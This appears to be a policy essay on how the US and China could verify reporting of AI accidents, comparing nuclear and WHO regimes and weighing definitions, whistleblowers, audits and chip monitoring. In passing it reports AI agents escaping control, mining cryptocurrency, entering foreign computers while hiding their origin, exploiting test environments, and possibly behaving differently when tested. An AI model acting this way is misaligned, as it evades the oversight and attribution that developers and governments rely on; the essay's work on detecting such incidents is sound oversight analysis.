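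Unlike a nuclear accident, most AI accidents leave nothing for a neighbouring country to measure. The evidence of ROME's cryptocurrency mining, for example, was inside Alibaba's own systems. An agent that enters a foreign computer does leave traces, but those at Hugging Face didn't reveal that OpenAI's models were responsible. Scientists can often use wind and isotope data to trace radioactive material to its source, but an agent can hide its origin by routing its traffic through other people's accounts and machines.

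### What the WHO can do with a rumour

The International Health Regulations, which countries revised in 2005 after SARS, depend less on physical traces. A government must assess a worrying outbreak within 48 hours and, if it qualifies, tell the WHO within another 24 hours. A few diseases, including smallpox and SARS, always qualify. Other events qualify if they meet at least two of four criteria, which include a serious effect on public health and a significant risk of international spread.

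The regulations also let the WHO act on information from doctors, journalists or anyone else. The WHO can protect the source's identity where there is good reason, and it must ask the government concerned to verify the information. The government has 24 hours to give a first reply. If it refuses the WHO's help, the WHO may share what it knows with other countries when the danger justifies it.

At the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, the WHO noticed reports of pneumonia in Wuhan on 31 December 2019 and asked Beijing about them the next day. China did reply, on 3 January, but this was later than the rules require, and the reply did not disclose that people were infecting one another. The WHO had no power to send in inspectors, and when a team of its experts visited Wuhan in early 2021, China would not give them the raw data on the earliest patients.

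| | Nuclear convention | Health regulations | US-China incident channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| What requires a notice | A release that may cross a border and affect safety | A listed disease, or an event that meets two of four criteria | Nothing published |
| Deadline | At once | 24 hours after the assessment | Nothing published |
| What outsiders can go on | Their own radiation monitors | Unofficial reports, which the government must answer | Whatever they already know |

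There are plenty of unofficial reports about AI, such as Frontier Security's on Kimi K3, but no body has the right to ask a government about such a report and get an answer by the next day. The two countries could copy this part of the health system without an international agency by agreeing that each may send questions as well as warnings through the channel.

Officials could lie in reply, but a false answer is a specific statement that evidence may later contradict. Because the other government would be entitled to an honest reply, a false one would also make their silence about the accident concealment. And it would help outsiders tell whether the officials were lying or had been deceived by their own country's companies.

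### Agreeing on what to report

Six possible checks, listed roughly from least to most intrusive, are a shared definition of an accident, protection for whistleblowers, exchanges between companies, joint testing, audits of logs and monitoring of computing sites. Most research on verifying AI agreements is about how to catch a country that trains a forbidden model or builds a secret data centre, rather than one that hides an accident. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) examines ten methods for doing that. Accidents are harder to detect in some ways, because they can happen in a legal laboratory and be over in an hour.

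A shared definition of a reportable incident would expose almost nothing secret. It wouldn't reveal an accident by itself, but a government could no longer honestly say that it didn't think the event counted. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the wording matters. It points out that the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 mostly require reports only after harm has happened. A developer whose model's weights have leaked may never learn what harm followed, because the harm happens on someone else's computers.

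Their alternative borrows the idea of diseases that always qualify. Three events would call for immediate international escalation, even if no harm has followed: a model helps someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, someone takes a model's weights, or a developer loses control of a model. A serious near miss would trigger a milder alert. Reports with a common cause would be counted together, so a fault that does slight damage in fifty companies could qualify as one large incident.

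Gomez and colleagues tried their criteria on ten cases, some of them partly hypothetical. The criteria led to escalation in five cases, an alert in two and no international action in three. They excluded one of those three, a military targeting case, because existing rules usually leave out military AI. The US and Chinese governments would probably insist on the same exclusion, which would keep some of the most dangerous accidents out of the channel.

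A company could evade any definition by describing an accident as something else, such as a hacker's break-in. If the definition set a numerical threshold, some companies would report figures just below it, as Chinese provinces did with their death ceilings. The two governments could find weak spots with little effort by reviewing past cases together, such as Hugging Face and ROME, and asking whether the definition would have required each government to send a warning. They could do this within months, since it requires no new technology.

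### Whistleblowers

An engineer who saw the accident can report things that no outside instrument can measure. Suppose ten people know about a hidden accident and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it (these figures are invented). The chance that at least one reports it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If legal protection raises each person's chance to 15%, the chance of at least one report rises to about 80%. A company can counter this by telling fewer people. With only three witnesses, the same protection raises the chance from 14% to 39%.

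Deciding whom a witness may tell is difficult. A Chinese engineer who took an accident report to American officials could be prosecuted for espionage, and an American who took one to Chinese officials might be too. More realistically, each government could protect people who report to its own regulator and promise the other government that it will investigate serious cases. That would help when a company deceives its government, but not when the government itself wants the accident hidden.

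Insiders may also reveal too much, since explaining how an agent escaped may require describing the system it escaped from. Some reports will be mistaken or malicious, so governments should respond to a single tip by asking questions rather than making accusations.

### Exchanges between companies

AI companies might tell each other about near misses that no law requires them to report. The nuclear industry has done this since 1989, when power-station operators founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators in response to Chernobyl. Its members, including Chinese and American companies, share fault reports and review one another's plants in confidence to prevent accidents. Members would be less candid if the reports were published.

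An AI version could reveal that several developers had seen agents exploit the same weakness in a popular test environment, when each might otherwise think it had an isolated bug. It could also help victims such as Hugging Face find out where an agent came from, if developers agreed to answer quickly when another company sent them suspicious records.

The simplest way to cheat is to share old or trivial failures and withhold embarrassing ones. Even honest companies may be unable to share everything, because details of an escape may include an unpatched software flaw, and Chinese rules restrict sharing such flaws abroad. American lawyers might worry about competition law and export controls. Companies could begin by describing what went wrong without sharing the code or the working attack. EconoTimes reports that Kyle Chan of Brookings also thinks cooperation might start with limited, non-sensitive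 technical information.

### Joint testing

Bessent's planned discussion of testing methods is a modest step towards testing models together. Gilad Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("What should the China-US AI dialogue discuss next?"), goes further and proposes that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system.

After an accident, a joint team could rerun the same model in the same situation to see whether it repeats the behaviour. If a government had blamed a hacker but the model escaped in eight of twenty runs, the government's explanation would look doubtful. The test couldn't prove what happened in the original accident, and the model might behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

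A developer could also give testers an improved version of the model. Testers can guard against this if the developer has already registered a digital fingerprint of each model, a short code calculated from the model's files that changes if anyone alters them. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the model, but testers can use it to confirm that they have the version the company was running in March. A company could still fail to register the dangerous version.

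The United States would gain less from joint tests than China would. American testers can already download most leading Chinese models, but the best American ones are closed, and Brookings lists China's access to American models among the issues the two governments need to resolve. Each side would also learn what the other's models can do in areas such as hacking. If Chinese officials learned the questions in CAISI's private tests, Chinese companies could train models to pass them, and American companies could do the same with China's private tests.

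### Auditors with access to logs

Logs are the best evidence of what happened inside a laboratory, as Alibaba's and Anthropic's researchers both found. An outside auditor who can read them may discover accidents that the developer missed or hid.

Auditors need software that searches every run for signs of trouble, plus records from other systems, such as firewall alerts, to show them where to look, because reading a random sample would not be enough. An auditor who picked 1,000 of Anthropic's 141,006 test runs at random would have had about a 2% chance of including any of the three incidents that the company's first review found. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have needed to read about 89,000 runs.

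A dishonest company might delete the relevant logs, or run a risky test on machines that keep none. If the company gave an outside body a fingerprint of each day's logs, auditors could detect later changes or deletions. The company would keep the logs themselves on site until someone had a reason to ask for them. But a fingerprint can't reveal an event that nobody recorded, so auditors would also have to compare the logs with the company's computing and electricity use and look for gaps.

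This check puts far more secrets at risk than the earlier ones. Training logs can reveal how a company builds its models, and other records may contain customers' conversations. Anthropic let METR see evidence that it kept from the public, but a Chinese auditor in San Francisco, or an American one in Hangzhou, would see far less. Auditors from a country that both sides trust could work on the company's premises and take away only the answers to agreed questions. These auditors should not be allowed to sell the company anything else, to avoid the trouble China had with its air-monitoring firms.

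### Watching large computing sites

Governments can already find many large data centres in satellite pictures, because the buildings need a great deal of power and cooling. The pictures show that a site exists but not what it is used for. To help check this, *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that AI chips occasionally save a copy of part of the model they are training. Inspectors would later collect some of the chips and check whether the copies matched the developer's account of its training.

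If a company quietly retrained a model after it escaped, inspectors might be able to use such copies to show that an earlier version had existed, and perhaps to test it. Monitoring could also show whether a company that had promised to stop training after an accident had done so. But monitoring would not record what an agent did during a brief escape, which uses a tiny share of a data centre's capacity. So although this is the most intrusive check on the list, it would reveal fewer laboratory accidents than an ordinary audit of logs.

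A government could evade chip monitoring by spreading work over many small sites, renting computers abroad or using undeclared chips. Even this imperfect check would require a government to reveal how many chips it has and how heavily it uses them. China's disclosures would also show Washington how well US export controls were working.

The technology for verifying an agreement is also not ready. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) concluded that states could "eventually" verify rules on large-scale AI through six largely independent approaches. One relies on security features built into the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, including whistleblowers. But much of the hardware had not yet been built or tested against determined cheating. Chips already in use are another obstacle, because neither government would trust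 a device that the other had designed. In July 2025 the CAC summoned Nvidia over suspected backdoors in chips it sold to China.

### Objections in Beijing

Chinese officials say they want to talk but object to the terms. An article in the state newspaper China Daily, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* ("China-US dialogue and cooperation on AI help control risks", 2026), complained that Washington calls for cooperation on AI while restricting exports of advanced technology to China. Chinese commentators cited by Asia Times suspected that the Trump administration wanted the talks because it feared losing the AI race. This distrust is older than the present dispute. CNAS's *The U.S. and China Need Ground Rules for AI Dangers* (2022) describes retired Chinese officers who saw the Pentagon's AI ethics principles as a bad-faith way to avoid limits on autonomous weapons.

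The complaint about export restrictions is a good reason for Beijing to refuse monitoring of its computing sites, because inspectors would collect the information American officials need to tighten those restrictions. It is a poor reason to refuse a shared definition or a duty to answer questions, since neither would reveal anything about chips. American inspectors could learn a lot from a Chinese company's logs, but Chinese inspectors could learn at least as much from an American company's.

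Beijing would also prefer a wider forum. Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026) quotes a Foreign Ministry spokesperson who called the United Nations the "main channel" but said China was willing to keep talking to the United States directly. In November, after the United States and nine other countries signed a declaration on AI, the ministry objected to closed, exclusive groups, according to the Chinese news site Jiemian. A bilateral channel doesn't prevent a global one. Other countries could adopt a definition that the two largest AI powers agreed on, and if an accident spread to Singapore or Brazil, those countries would clearly be entitled to a warning too.

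### Objections in Washington

Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The United States also left the WHO in January 2026, so his administration is unlikely to want an AI agency with similar powers. But a promise to report accidents would not limit what American companies may build, and Trump has already accepted the channel. The more intrusive checks would take some of those companies' time and money, so his objection to those checks is stronger.

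Others doubt that China would keep its word. Drexel has advised Washington to expect little from agreements, and a government willing to hide an accident from its own public might well hide one from a rival. This is a strong argument against relying on the channel alone, but a weaker one against adding checks, because governments usually demand checks when they don't trust each other. Under a 1987 missile treaty, American inspectors spent thirteen years at the gates of a missile factory in Votkinsk, Russia, while Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same in Utah. However, accidents are much harder to count than missiles, and inspectors at a gate would not see an AI model leave.

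The US government also worries that inspectors would steal secrets. China and the United States have both dealt with that risk under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which subjects their chemical plants to international inspections. When the Senate approved the treaty, it required that samples collected in the United States be analyzed there. AI logs could likewise stay in the country being inspected, but inspectors would still leave knowing any training methods they had understood.

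The two governments could try the channel on accidents that are already public without settling these arguments first. Beijing could ask what OpenAI knew about its agent's visit to the Australian government website, and when. Washington could ask whether anyone had instructed MiniMax's M4 to attack the company's own systems, or what disabled the robotaxis in Wuhan. Each government would learn whether the other has anyone able to answer, and the companies have already admitted most of the embarrassing details.
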